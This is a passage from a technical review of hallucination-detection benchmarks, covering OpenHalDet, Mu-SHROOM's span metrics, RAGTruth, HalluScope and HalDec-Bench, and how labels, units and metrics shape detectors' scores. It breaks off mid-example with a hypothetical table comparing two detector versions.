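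GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, by comparing it with the reference answers and, where the dataset has them, with known wrong answers. Li's team then leaves out the abstentions. The table gives the average AUROC over all datasets for six of the detectors:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.784 | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.733 |
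| MIND | 0.757 | 0.755 | 0.742 | 0.757 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.697 | 0.672 | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| Perplexity | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| Stated confidence | 0.638 | 0.580 | 0.595 | 0.618 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.603 | 0.621 | 0.588 | 0.584 |

For every generator, the best of the 16 detectors is either SAPLMA or MIND, both of which are probes. SAPLMA trains on 60% of the labelled answers, which come from the same datasets as the test answers and were labelled by the same judge, so it can learn the judge's biases as well as the signs of hallucination. These averages also don't show whether it would work on a new dataset, where Dubanowska and colleagues found that probes fail.

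SAPLMA scored near chance on RAGTruth in PARALLAX, which used activations from a model that had not written the text. In OpenHalDet, where each generator writes its own answers to RAGTruth's prompts, SAPLMA scores between 0.70 and 0.78. The labels also differ, but the comparison supports the suspicion that PARALLAX's set-up was not a fair test of probes.

Performance also varies widely by task. For Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA reaches 0.93 on tool calls and 0.67 on summaries. No detector gets above 0.70 on summaries for any of the four main generators. The labels may partly explain the low scores on summaries. The references are one-sentence summaries by BBC journalists, like those in the study by Maynez and colleagues. A summary can be faithful to the article but not match the reference because it picks out a different point, and the judge's instructions don't make clear how to label it.

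Some of the smaller differences are noise. The test set for HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, has only 33 answers per generator, and SAPLMA's 0.78 there for Llama-3.2-3B has a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.94. Li and colleagues also choose the direction of each detector's score on the test set, so a detector that ranks answers backwards is scored as if it had ranked them forwards, and no score can fall below 0.5. On 33 answers, a detector that guessed at random would average about 0.59, assuming 10 of one class and 23 of the other, a split that fits the published scores.

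The best argument for a shared protocol is that OpenHalDet and the study by Janiak's team rank semantic entropy and perplexity in opposite order. Both had Llama-3.1-8B answer TriviaQA questions without examples, and both used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers. Janiak's team found an AUROC of 0.832 for semantic entropy and 0.789 for perplexity, while in OpenHalDet the scores are 0.709 and 0.910.

Several smaller choices differ. Janiak's team sampled ten answers per question for semantic entropy, while Li's team sampled five. The generator and judge prompts are also different. Janiak's labels count "I don't know" as a hallucination, while OpenHalDet discards it. The Helsinki annotators counted it as sound because it makes no false claim. The treatment of refusals matters little on TriviaQA, where Llama refused only 39 of 3,842 questions. But on SQuAD, with examples in the prompt, it refused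 924 of 4,150, and these refusals make up more than a quarter of the answers that Janiak's labels count as hallucinated. A detector could therefore score well on SQuAD partly by recognizing refusals.

OpenHalDet removes such differences within its own results, so a gap between two of its detectors does not come from different prompts or samples. This consistency doesn't establish that its choices were right. Errors in its labels affect all 16 detectors, but not equally. As with ROUGE-L and answer length, the labels favor any detector that happens to track their errors. The judge is prompted to flag "fabricated facts", while the paper describes the rule as flagging unsupported content. A true detail that the reference lacks is unsupported but not fabricated. The Helsinki results suggest that judges resolve this kind of ambiguity differently, and that switching from GPT-4o-mini to another model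 could change many labels. Li and colleagues caution that their labels are not "human-certified factuality judgments".

A modest remedy would be to have people label a few hundred of OpenHalDet's answers, spread over the tasks, and publish the judge's error rates for each task. Valjakka and colleagues recommend this kind of check for any automatic label. They add that the annotators must judge answers by what the benchmark is meant to measure, because annotators who instead judge faithfulness to the reference could agree perfectly with an automatic judge that makes the same mistake.

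### Human labels revised with a model's help

Human labels also contain errors, as Honovich and colleagues found in the datasets they pooled. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for such errors in two of those datasets, SummEval (1,600 news summaries) and QAGS-C (235).

The Helsinki audit used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge every summary, give a reason and quote the first unsupported span, if any. Two of the paper's authors then decided again on cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. Before deciding, they saw the original label and both models' reasons and quoted spans.

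After adjudication, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. On SummEval the gains were two to four points, assuming the 142 unreviewed conflicts would have been resolved like the first 100. When both models disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval.

Atasoy and colleagues take this as a sign that models catch subtle errors that the original annotators overlooked. The adjudicators may also have found the models' explanations persuasive whether or not they were right. Regrouping the published results shows how closely their decisions followed the quoted spans:

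| | Conflicts | Adjudicators chose "hallucinated" |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model quoted a span | 101 | 94 (93%) |
| Neither model quoted a span | 40 | 13 (33%) |

Both explanations fit this pattern. A quoted span is easy to check against the article, so a reader who accepts it may simply be following good evidence. The new labels would then be better than the old ones, which is reasonable to expect for clear contradictions such as a wrong date. But the adjudicators worked from their own definitions of hallucination. For a borderline phrase, like FaithBench's "questionable" cases, a confident explanation that names the exact words could easily sway them, and they saw no equally detailed defense of the summary.

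Two features of the procedure favor the models regardless of what the adjudicators thought. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by a vote among the two of them, the two models and the original label, so two models that agreed with each other would always win. This can have affected at most 22 cases, the number on which the adjudicators initially disagreed. More importantly, nobody reviewed the summaries on which both models agreed with the original label, about 85% of the total. If the label and both models were wrong about one of these, the error stayed and counted as a correct verdict for each model, whereas the review could find label errors that had cost both models points. Judges also score higher on labels that another judge supplied, as TRIVIA+ showed, and here the labels are partly the judges' own.

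The study is still useful for finding suspicious labels, since reading 141 conflicts takes far less work than reading 1,835 summaries. To measure how much the models swayed the adjudicators, new annotators could label the same 141 summaries, mixed with a random sample of summaries on which everyone had agreed. They would not see any verdicts. If they also chose "hallucinated" for about 93% of the 141, the models had probably found real errors. The random sample would show how often the models and the original annotators had made the same errors.

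## Mu-SHROOM: scoring where in the text the error lies

When a benchmark has one label for a whole answer, a detector can get the label right without finding the error. Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition for hallucination detectors, asked teams to mark the exact characters that are wrong. The organizers' report, *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), covers answers from 38 language models in 14 languages, and 2,618 submissions from 43 teams. The previous year's competition asked teams only to judge each output as a whole. The best teams in its two tracks reached accuracies of 84.7% and 81.3%, according to *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024).

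### Soft and hard labels

At least three people read each Mu-SHROOM answer. The organizers told them to mark as few characters as possible, but they still chose different boundaries. Suppose a generator writes "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1923 and carries trains and cars." The bridge opened in March 1932, so two annotators might mark "1923" while a third marks "March 1923".

Mu-SHROOM records this disagreement in a soft label, which is the share of annotators who marked each character. The soft label is 1 for the four digits of "1923", 1/3 for "March" and 0 for the rest. The hard label covers only the characters that more than half of the annotators marked, in this case "1923".

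Detectors get two scores. One is the rank correlation between the detector's probability for each character and the soft labels. It depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a detector that halved all of them would get the same score. The other compares the characters that the detector marks with the hard label, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = characters in both / characters in either

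A team from the University of California, Santa Cruz, came first in five languages. Its method, described in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), retrieves background text, identifies the hallucinated content and then maps it to characters in the answer. The team also tried combining several systems by treating each as an annotator, much as the organizers had combined people's marks into soft labels.

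### One wrong date at each level

Suppose three detectors each mark one span in the sentence about the bridge. The sentence makes two claims, one about the opening date and one about the traffic, and the hard label is "1923".

| Scored by | Marks "opened in March 1923" | Marks "23" | Marks "trains and cars" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response or sentence | right | right | right |
| Claim | 2 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right | 0 of 2 right |
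| Word F1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Character F1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Character IoU | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exact span F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector in the first column marks 20 characters, of which 4 are in the label. Its precision is 4/20 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.33 and an IoU of 0.20. On a single answer, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank detectors in the same order. Exact span F1 gives credit only for spans whose boundaries match the label exactly, so all three detectors score 0.

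A response label is enough to decide whether to show a user an answer, but not to tell that the third detector flagged the sentence for a bad reason. In a longer answer, sentence labels would narrow down where the error is, but the third detector would still get credit. Claim labels allow the date and the traffic to be scored separately, and span labels also make it possible to measure how precisely the detector located the date.

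Belikova and Rykov give a similar example in which one prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels apply to characters, words, names or sentences. All four kinds of label are called "span-level".

### RAGTruth's spans and error classes

RAGTruth, described in earlier sections as a source of natural errors for testing detectors, also has labels showing where the errors lie within responses. Niu and colleagues gave the same 2,965 tasks to six generators and collected 17,790 responses. Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated spans in each response, and a third reviewed the response if their marks differed considerably. The annotators found 14,289 spans in 7,664 responses.

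Each span belongs to one of four classes:

- An evident conflict plainly contradicts the source, for example with a wrong number or name.
- A subtle conflict changes the meaning, often by replacing a term with a stronger or weaker one.
- Evident baseless information is an invented detail.
- Subtle baseless information is an inference or sentiment that goes beyond the source.

The annotators added a separate tag to unsupported details that may be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. Researchers can use this tag to exclude such details without relabelling anything.

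Niu and colleagues used these labels to find patterns that a yes or no for each response could not show. Detectors catch evident errors more often than subtle ones, and errors in summaries and answers to questions tend to come near the end of the response.

A benchmark that measures hallucination rates would also rank some models differently depending on whether it counted hallucinated responses or hallucinated spans. Mistral-7B hallucinated in the most responses, 1,953 compared with 1,677 for Llama-2-13B, but Llama-2-13B had more hallucinated spans, 3,799 compared with 3,562. GPT-3.5 hallucinated in slightly fewer responses than GPT-4 (401 compared with 406) but had more hallucinated spans (533 compared with 485).

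RAGTruth's annotators sometimes marked much longer spans than Mu-SHROOM's rule would allow. In one example, the source gives 24 to 30 weeks as the best time for ultrasound pictures, and the response gives 20 to 32 weeks. The annotators marked "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", a span of 58 characters. A detector that marked only the two wrong numbers would find 4 of those characters, for a character F1 of 0.13.

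Differences like this probably explain part of the gap between response-level and span-level scores on RAGTruth. GPT-4-Turbo's F1 was 63.4% for whole responses and 28.3% for characters. But its character-level precision was only 18.4%, so most of the text it marked was outside the annotators' spans.

### From spans to a response, but not back

A simple rule can turn span verdicts into a response verdict, for example by counting a response as hallucinated if it contains any marked span. Shen used this rule on RAGTruth's labels and acknowledged that it ignores the type and severity of the errors. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses only response-level scores on RAGTruth, to keep its comparisons consistent across datasets.

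A verdict can't be converted back into spans, because many different spans lead to the same verdict. If a detector only labels the sentence about the bridge as hallucinated, the label could refer to the date, the traffic or the name of the city. Locating the error requires a second method, and the score then depends on both.

False alarms also accumulate when sentence verdicts are combined into a verdict on the whole response. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences, independently. If one flagged sentence is enough to flag a response, the detector would flag a sound ten-sentence response with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Requiring two flagged sentences would reduce this to about 9% but would miss more responses with a single error. Two teams using different rules could therefore get quite different response scores from the same detector.

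### How splitting changes a claim score

A further complication with claims is that someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. The sentence about the bridge could be two claims or five: the bridge opened, it opened in March, it opened in 1923, it carries trains, and it carries cars. Only one claim is false either way, so the proportion of false claims is either a half or a fifth.

Many hallucination scores divide by the number of claims. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines a response's score as the average severity of its claims:

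score = (1 / number of claims) × sum of severities

Each severity is between 0 and 1. If the wrong year has a severity of 1 and every other claim has a severity of 0, the sentence scores 0.5 when split into two claims and 0.2 when split into five. A generator could therefore appear to improve only because the splitter began dividing its correct statements into more claims.

The same choice affects detectors' scores. A detector that never flagged anything would be right on half of the claims in the first case and four-fifths in the second. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% both times, but balanced accuracy cannot correct for a splitter that drops or garbles the false claim. For instance, "It opened in 1923" cannot be checked unless the splitter replaces "it" with the name of the bridge. Splitters also differ in whether they keep opinions and other unverifiable statements.

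Belikova and Rykov therefore treat splitting as part of the detector. To compare methods, they suggest converting verdicts on claims into verdicts on fixed sentences. This reduces the splitter's effect but locates errors less precisely.

### How much annotators' boundaries differ

Mu-SHROOM publishes each annotator's marks, so Belikova and Rykov could measure how much the boundaries vary. In 154 English items with 1,665 sets of marks, or about 11 annotators per item, they found 6,280 pairs of annotators who had both marked something in the same item but not exactly the same characters. If the annotators were spread evenly over the items, that is about three-quarters of all possible pairs.

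In 1,403 of the differing pairs (22.3%), both annotators marked the same number of separate spans, but one's marks were nested inside the other's, as with "1923" and "March 1923". Both annotators found the same error, and neither boundary is clearly wrong.

Belikova and Rykov then treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored that person's marks against two references built from the other annotators' marks. The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of the others marked, and the union contains those that at least one of them marked.

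Their own metric, Span Coverage F1, accepts any prediction that lies entirely within a reference span:

- Precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span.
- Recall is the share of reference spans that contain at least one entire predicted span.
- Span Coverage F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

If the reference is "1923", this metric gives "23" a perfect score and "March 1923" zero. The table compares it with four other metrics. Belikova and Rykov adapted DetEval-1D from a metric for scoring programs that find text in images. It normally requires a prediction to cover at least 80% of the reference span, and at least 40% of the prediction to lie inside that span.

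| Metric | Majority | Union | Nested in the union | Partial overlap | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.664 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.551 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.406 | 0.014 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.347 | 1.000 |

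The first two columns use the same annotators' marks. Exact span F1 falls from 0.288 to 0.071 because the union is usually wider than what any one person marked, so the boundaries rarely match. Span Coverage F1 rises from 0.410 to 0.750 because a wider reference can contain more of the predictions.

This rise follows from how the metric works and is not evidence that it measures detection better. The metric is useful if a benchmark's spans are meant to mark regions containing an error, and a detector should be free to mark a smaller part. But more than three-quarters of the differing pairs are not nested, and Span Coverage F1 gives lower scores than character F1 when spans only partly overlap.

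The last column shows its main weakness. Belikova and Rykov predicted only a single character inside each reference span. These predictions covered an average of 3.1% of the reference characters, yet Span Coverage F1 was a perfect 1.000. They therefore recommend reporting it with an overlap metric, such as character IoU.

Splitting a prediction can also raise the score. A detector that marks one long phrase correctly and raises one false alarm elsewhere has a precision of 50%. If it marks nine separate characters within that phrase instead of the whole phrase, nine of its ten spans lie inside the reference and its precision is 90%, although it has found nothing new.

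An individual annotator's marks had an average IoU of 0.561 with what the majority of the others marked, so a detector scoring about that on these items would agree with the majority about as well as a typical annotator does. A detector could score higher by predicting what most annotators would mark, since individual annotators have habits that the majority does not share.

### When two scores are comparable

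Belikova and Rykov express a detector's score as an average over the benchmark's items:

S(d; B) = average of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)

Here d is the detector and B is the benchmark. The detector receives the input x, the generator's output y and the available evidence E. Π converts the detector's verdict into the benchmark's unit, for example by applying a threshold or combining spans, and μ compares the result with the label ℓ. Everything except d belongs to the benchmark or to the way the two are connected, so a score of 0.6 depends on these as well as on the detector. Similarly, the hallucination rate measured on a leaderboard depends on more than the generator.

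They consider scores from two benchmarks directly comparable only if six things are sufficiently compatible: what counts as a hallucination, the unit, the label set, the conversion, the metric and the items. They don't define "sufficiently", so a strict reader could rule out almost every comparison. A practical approach is to run the detectors on the same items and change one element at a time, as they did when they replaced the majority with the union.

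That particular change happened between two of the competitions. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, describe a successor to Mu-SHROOM that covers answers to questions about images. It also reports IoU, but its formula uses every character that any annotator marked. For the sentence about the bridge, the reference would be "March 1923" instead of "1923":

| Detector marks | IoU with the majority | IoU with the union |
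|---|---|---|
| "opened in March 1923" | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "23" | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The two rules rank the detectors in opposite order, so a team whose IoU changed between 2025 and 2026 could not tell from the two scores whether its detector had improved, even if the task had not also switched to images.

The best systems in 2026 averaged an IoU of 0.51 over four languages. Part of that score comes from answers without marked errors, which make up 15.5% to 25.5% of the test set, depending on the language. IoU is undefined when neither the annotators nor the detector marked anything, so the organizers score an answer without marked errors as 1 if the detector also marked nothing and 0 otherwise. A detector that never marked anything would therefore average 0.155 to 0.255. The submitted systems marked nothing in 30.7% to 46.0% of answers, so they must have missed many errors. Vázquez and colleagues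 recommend a separate score for answers without marked errors. Response-level sensitivity and specificity would provide one, using the benchmark's existing labels.

Small differences between the leading systems also mean little. When the organizers repeatedly resampled the test set, the top English team's rank on one of the three scores had a 95% interval from 1st to 10th.

### The cost of finer labels

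People agree less about smaller units of text. RAGTruth's annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of spans. Asking for the type of error adds more uncertainty. In SHROOM-Visions, the best average correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.46 when detectors also had to name the right type out of five. Rankings also became less stable. Depending on the language, the correlation between teams' ranks on randomly chosen model outputs and their ranks on errors written by people was 0.80 to 0.87 without types and 0.58 to 0.85 with them.

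*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to do the labelling. For most of its data, Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about images, then Gemini-3-Pro inserted errors into the right answers and marked the existing errors in the wrong ones. It also assigned each error one of 12 types, such as misread text or faulty arithmetic. The 733 answers in the test set contain 3,375 marked spans, about 4.6 per answer.

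Three people then checked the labels of 100 test answers, judging the boundaries and types together. Two accepted 80% each, and the third accepted 76%. For 86% of the answers, at least two of the three accepted the labels. Jin and colleagues take this as confirmation that the labels are high quality.

The published rates of agreement between each pair of checkers were 76%, 74% and 66%. Together with the other figures, they determine how the votes were split:

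| Checkers who accepted the labels | Answers |
|---|---|
| All three | 54 |
| Two | 32 |
| One | 10 |
| None | 4 |

At least one checker objected to the labels of 46 of the 100 answers. The majority figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because a majority would have accepted about 88% even if the three had accepted labels at random at the same individual rates. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.25 for the first two pairs and 0.01 for the third. Kappa tends to be low when most verdicts are the same, but these values still suggest that the checkers often objected to different answers.

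Jin and colleagues say that the checkers mostly agreed on which spans were hallucinated but differed over the types, such as whether a wrong number was a misperceived quantity or a calculation error. This is plausible, but they don't report separate figures for spans and types. With little extra work, checkers could have judged each label's boundary and type separately. Users would then know whether the labels are good enough to test where detectors find errors, even if they are too uncertain to test how detectors classify them.

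Boundary conventions also affect the comparison between HalluScope's own detector and general-purpose models. Jin and colleagues tested them on MHALO, a separate benchmark of 2,000 items, with two metrics. One gives partial credit for overlapping spans, and the other requires an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match:

| Detector | Partial credit | IoU of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HalluScope-8B | 64.0 | 57.6 |
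| Gemini-3-Pro | 58.6 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5 | 52.1 | 40.2 |

HalluScope-8B leads Gemini-3-Pro by 5.4 points with partial credit and by 9.7 points under the stricter rule. Jin and colleagues observed that Gemini-3-Pro tends to extend its spans to neighboring words, so part of the wider lead may come from where the detectors draw boundaries rather than how many errors they find.

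## HalDec-Bench: results by generator, error type and position

*HalDec-Bench*, released in March 2026, is a collection of image descriptions. Its labels record which model wrote each description, the type of error and the faulty words, so a detector's results can be broken down by each. This shows whether the detector finds some models' errors more easily than others', whereas span labels alone show only where in an answer it finds errors.

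### Collecting errors from strong generators

Ten models described images in detail, and five others generated images from written descriptions. People labelled about 104,000 sentences and judged 16% of them incorrect. HalDec-Bench leaves out sentences they marked as unknown because they couldn't tell from the image, for example when an object was too small to recognize. Typical errors are small. For example, CogVLM, an open model, miscounted the skiers in a photograph, and GPT-4o misstated which way a bird was facing.

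Strong generators make far fewer errors. ShareGPT, an open model from 2023, made errors in 26.6% of its sentences, and GPT-5 in 6.5%. To find 1,000 incorrect sentences, people would have to read about 3,800 sentences by ShareGPT or 15,400 by GPT-5. Because GPT-5 also writes shorter descriptions, this would take about 3,400 images for GPT-5, compared with 430 for ShareGPT. HalDec-Bench used only about 500 images for GPT-5 and 2,000 for the older models. It therefore has about 4,680 incorrect sentences by ShareGPT but only 145 by GPT-5.

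A detector takes one sentence and its image and scores how well they match, from 0 to 100. HalDec-Bench computes AUROC separately for each generator's captions and averages the results. If all the captions were pooled, a detector could do well just by recognizing which model wrote a sentence, much as it could on RAGTruth by recognizing business descriptions. Judging by the published counts for the eight main generators, this shortcut alone would give a pooled AUROC of about 64 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 within each generator. Pooling would also give very little weight to the newest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote only 2.5% of the incorrect sentences.

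### What an average of 77.9 conceals

The table gives the AUROC (× 100) of four of the 21 detectors. The counts of incorrect sentences are approximate.

| Captions by | Incorrect sentences | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama-4 109B | Qwen-2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 4,680 (26.6%) | 85.4 | 85.2 | 80.8 | 73.6 |
| LLaVA | 2,900 (19.1%) | 86.0 | 86.2 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama-4 109B | 2,190 (14.8%) | 78.4 | 83.0 | 59.9 | 66.0 |
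| Qwen-2 | 1,770 (11.2%) | 85.3 | 86.2 | 78.2 | 70.6 |
| CogVLM | 630 (8.5%) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 77.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1,050 (8.2%) | 72.3 | 80.7 | 67.8 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 190 (7.6%) | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.2 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5 | 145 (6.5%) | 69.8 | 75.8 | 65.8 | 61.9 |
| Average | | 77.9 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-5 averages 77.9, but its scores vary widely by generator, and only its score on Llama-4 is close to that average. It averages 82.2 on the six older generators, scoring about 85 or 86 on four of them, and 65.1 on the two newest. On Gemini 3 Pro it scores 60.4, not far above chance. The pattern is similar for generated images, where GPT-5 scores 84.9 on images by Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 67.4 on those by Gemini 3 Pro Image.

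HalDec-Bench concludes that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. It measures strength with MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, and finds that GPT-5-mini, as a detector, tended to score lower on captions by models with higher MMMU results. A generator's error rate is a less reliable guide to how hard its errors are to detect. CogVLM and GPT-4o are wrong about equally often, but GPT-5 scores 13 points lower on GPT-4o's captions. CogVLM writes 3.7 sentences per image and GPT-4o writes 6.4, so CogVLM may partly avoid errors by describing less.

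Wrong labels could explain part of the difference. The team rechecked 539 sentences and found that 97% of the labels were right. The remaining errors matter more for strong generators, which make fewer real mistakes. Suppose 15 of every 1,000 sentences are sound but labelled incorrect. They would make up about 6% of the sentences labelled incorrect for ShareGPT and 20% for Gemini 3 Pro. A detector that made no mistakes would then have an AUROC of about 97 on ShareGPT and 90 on Gemini 3 Pro.

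Labels for stronger models' captions may also be less certain. *AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025), which presented an earlier version of the benchmark, reported annotator agreement (Fleiss's kappa) of 0.40 for CogVLM's captions but only 0.22 for GPT-4o's. The team settled conflicting labels by hand, but sentences that annotators disagree on are probably harder for detectors too. Even so, label errors would have to be very common to explain why the best of the 21 detectors scores only 62.2 on Gemini 3 Pro's captions.

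Qwen3-30B achieved that best score, which may be partly due to chance. *HalDec-Bench* gives no margins of error, but a standard formula for the uncertainty of AUROC puts them at about 4 points on Gemini 3 Pro's captions, 5 on GPT-5's and less than 1 on ShareGPT's. Qwen3-30B scores 8 points higher than the much larger Qwen3-235B on Gemini 3 Pro's captions but 7 points lower on GPT-5's.

A single easy generator can also change a detector's rank. On generated images, Qwen3-235B has a published average of 66.5, fourth of the seven detectors listed. That average covers four image generators and omits the model's score of 83.0 on Stable Diffusion. With all five included, Qwen3-235B would average 69.8 and rank second, unless the 83.0 is a copying error.

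A detector with a modest AUROC can still be useful. Llama-4 109B has an AUROC of 67.8 on GPT-4o's captions, but keeping only the 20% of sentences it rated highest reduced the share of incorrect ones from 8.2% to 5.0%. That may be worthwhile for someone cleaning training data, who can discard most of the text, but it would not help someone who has to check every sentence of an answer.

### Scores by type of error

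The annotators sorted errors into eight types and an "other" category. For each type, the team averaged the scores that a detector gave to incorrect sentences, so a lower average is better. The averages were highest for wrong directions, such as saying that a person faces left when they face right, and for wrong numbers. Detectors therefore seem worst at catching these two types.

Because these averages leave out correct sentences, they also reflect how lenient a detector is in general. Suppose one detector gives every sentence with a wrong direction a score of 70 and every correct sentence 95, while another gives both kinds 50. The second looks better because its average on errors is lower, but only the first distinguishes errors from correct sentences.

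General leniency matters less when comparing error types for a single detector, since it raises the average for every type. But a detector could still be lenient about one subject, for example by giving high scores to any statement about direction, right or wrong. An AUROC that compares incorrect statements about direction with correct ones would be a fairer measure. Calculating it would first require finding the correct sentences that mention a direction, because the type labels cover only errors.

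Breaking results down by both error type and generator would require many more labels. GPT-5's 145 errors average about 18 for each of the eight types, which is too few to measure anything but very large differences.

### Trust in early sentences

Detectors give higher scores to sentences near the beginning of a caption, whether or not those sentences are correct, as HalDec-Bench shows for GPT-4o and Llama-4. Neither model was told a sentence's position or shown the rest of the caption, so both must be responding to something in the sentences themselves. Opening sentences usually give an overview of the image, and the researchers think models prefer such sentences because they are common in training data.

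The higher scores for opening sentences are partly justified, because these sentences are wrong less often than the second to fourth. The higher scores could even improve a detector's AUROC, but they also make an incorrect opening sentence more likely to pass. Computing AUROC separately for each position would show whether detectors are worse at separating correct from incorrect sentences at the beginning, or only give higher scores there.

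In a related experiment, the team paired each sentence with a random image and had Llama-4 400B compute the sentence's probability. The incorrect sentences were more probable on average than the correct ones. This could happen if models invent details that are typical of a scene, such as a clock on a kitchen wall. A detector that relied on plausibility would miss these errors. Llama-4 400B can't be relying only on plausibility, since it scores 81.1 on ShareGPT's captions.

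Showing a detector the preceding sentences did not clearly help. GPT-5-mini gained 1.1 points on ShareGPT's captions but lost 1.6 on CogVLM's. Llama-4 109B lost 3.7 points on CogVLM's captions, and HalDec-Bench reports that the extra text often made it fail to answer in the required format.

### Finding the faulty words

*HalDec-Bench* also tested whether four models could mark the faulty words in a sentence. The team told the models that the sentence contained an error, and accepted a marked span if its IoU with the annotators' span was at least 0.3. The best model, Llama-4 400B, scored 24.2%. The main text describes this score as the share of hallucinated segments that the model found, but the appendix defines it as the share of the model's marked spans that were right.

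The four did not include GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so 24.2% is weak evidence of how well the strongest detectors would do. The results show that judging a sentence and finding its error are partly separate skills. GPT-4o mini was better than Qwen-2.5 32B at marking errors (22.5% compared with 17.2%), although Saito and colleagues had found it worse at judging sentences (61.1 compared with 68.4).

The generators whose incorrect sentences are hardest to detect may not be the ones whose errors are hardest to locate. Llama-4 400B was worse at detecting incorrect sentences from GPT-4o than from ShareGPT, but it marked the errors in GPT-4o's sentences more accurately, 34.0% to 28.2%. GPT-4o's sentences are about four words shorter on average, which may make the faulty words easier to locate.

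### Detectors and their own errors

As a detector, Gemini 3 Pro averages 83.5 on the captions of the other seven generators and 54.2 on its own. Most of this drop must come from the difficulty of its captions, because the other 20 detectors average 54.9 on them and none scores above 63. HalDec-Bench interprets the drop as self-preference, a tendency to favor one's own output.

Comparing two detectors on both of their captions can help to separate the two explanations:

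| Detector | Gemini 3 Pro's captions | GPT-5's captions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 | 60.4 | 69.8 |

On its own captions, each detector is about 6 points behind the other. If only difficulty and general ability mattered, the better detector should lead on both sets. The two gaps total 12.2 points, with a margin of error of about nine points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The estimate is rough because there are few errors and those in the same caption may be related.

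The evidence for Llama-4 is firmer. Llama-4 109B beats Qwen-2.5 32B by 1.7 to 8.4 points on the captions of all seven other generators, but loses by 6.1 points on its own captions. That 6.1-point difference is based on about 2,190 errors and has a margin of error of about two points.

The team's own comparison does less to isolate self-preference. They divided each detector's score on a generator by that detector's average score, which adjusts for the detector's overall strength but not for the generator's difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro's ratio on its own captions would be 54.2/79.8, or 0.68. TripletCLIP, an image-matching model that is close to chance everywhere, would get 51.3/52.0, or 0.99, on the same captions. If no detector can judge a generator's captions, a strong detector's score drops much further below its average than a weak one's, so its ratio would be low even without self-preference.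 Comparing several detectors on the same generator avoids this problem.

A detector may also miss its own errors even if it doesn't prefer its own writing. If a model misreads which way a bird is facing when it writes a caption, it may misread the image the same way when it checks the caption. Researchers could test this by having another model reword the captions without correcting the errors. A detector that still missed the errors would probably have misread the image, while one that now caught them would have been swayed by the original wording.

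Research on LLM judges also suggests caution in interpreting self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four papers on self-preference and added control judgments that did not include the judge's own response. A judge can't favor itself in these, so any apparent bias must have another cause. The judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in the original experiments, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The effect became much smaller but did not disappear, similar to the result for Gemini 3 Pro after accounting for difficulty.

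Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had Gemma 3 classify five models' answers about images, including its own, as sound or as containing one of five types of error. It classified 54% of its own answers correctly, its second-highest accuracy across the five models, and 46% of Qwen3-VL's, its lowest. These accuracies depend on the mix of errors in each model's answers, so they don't rule out self-preference, but they show that a detector doesn't always do worst on its own output.

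### Tracking detectors as generators change

A fixed test set gets less relevant as the models that wrote it go out of use, but adding newer models can change a detector's average score. In November 2025, GPT-5 as a detector averaged 82.2 on the six generators then in HalDec-Bench. In March 2026, the team added captions by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5's average fell to 77.9. Its scores on the six older generators were identical in both versions, so the lower average does not mean that the detector got worse.

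The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a company releases a new version of its detector and tests both versions on four generators:

| Captions by | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 70 | 80 |
| Generator B | 68 | 80 |
| Generator C | 66 | 76 |
| Generator D, the newest | 64 | 58 |
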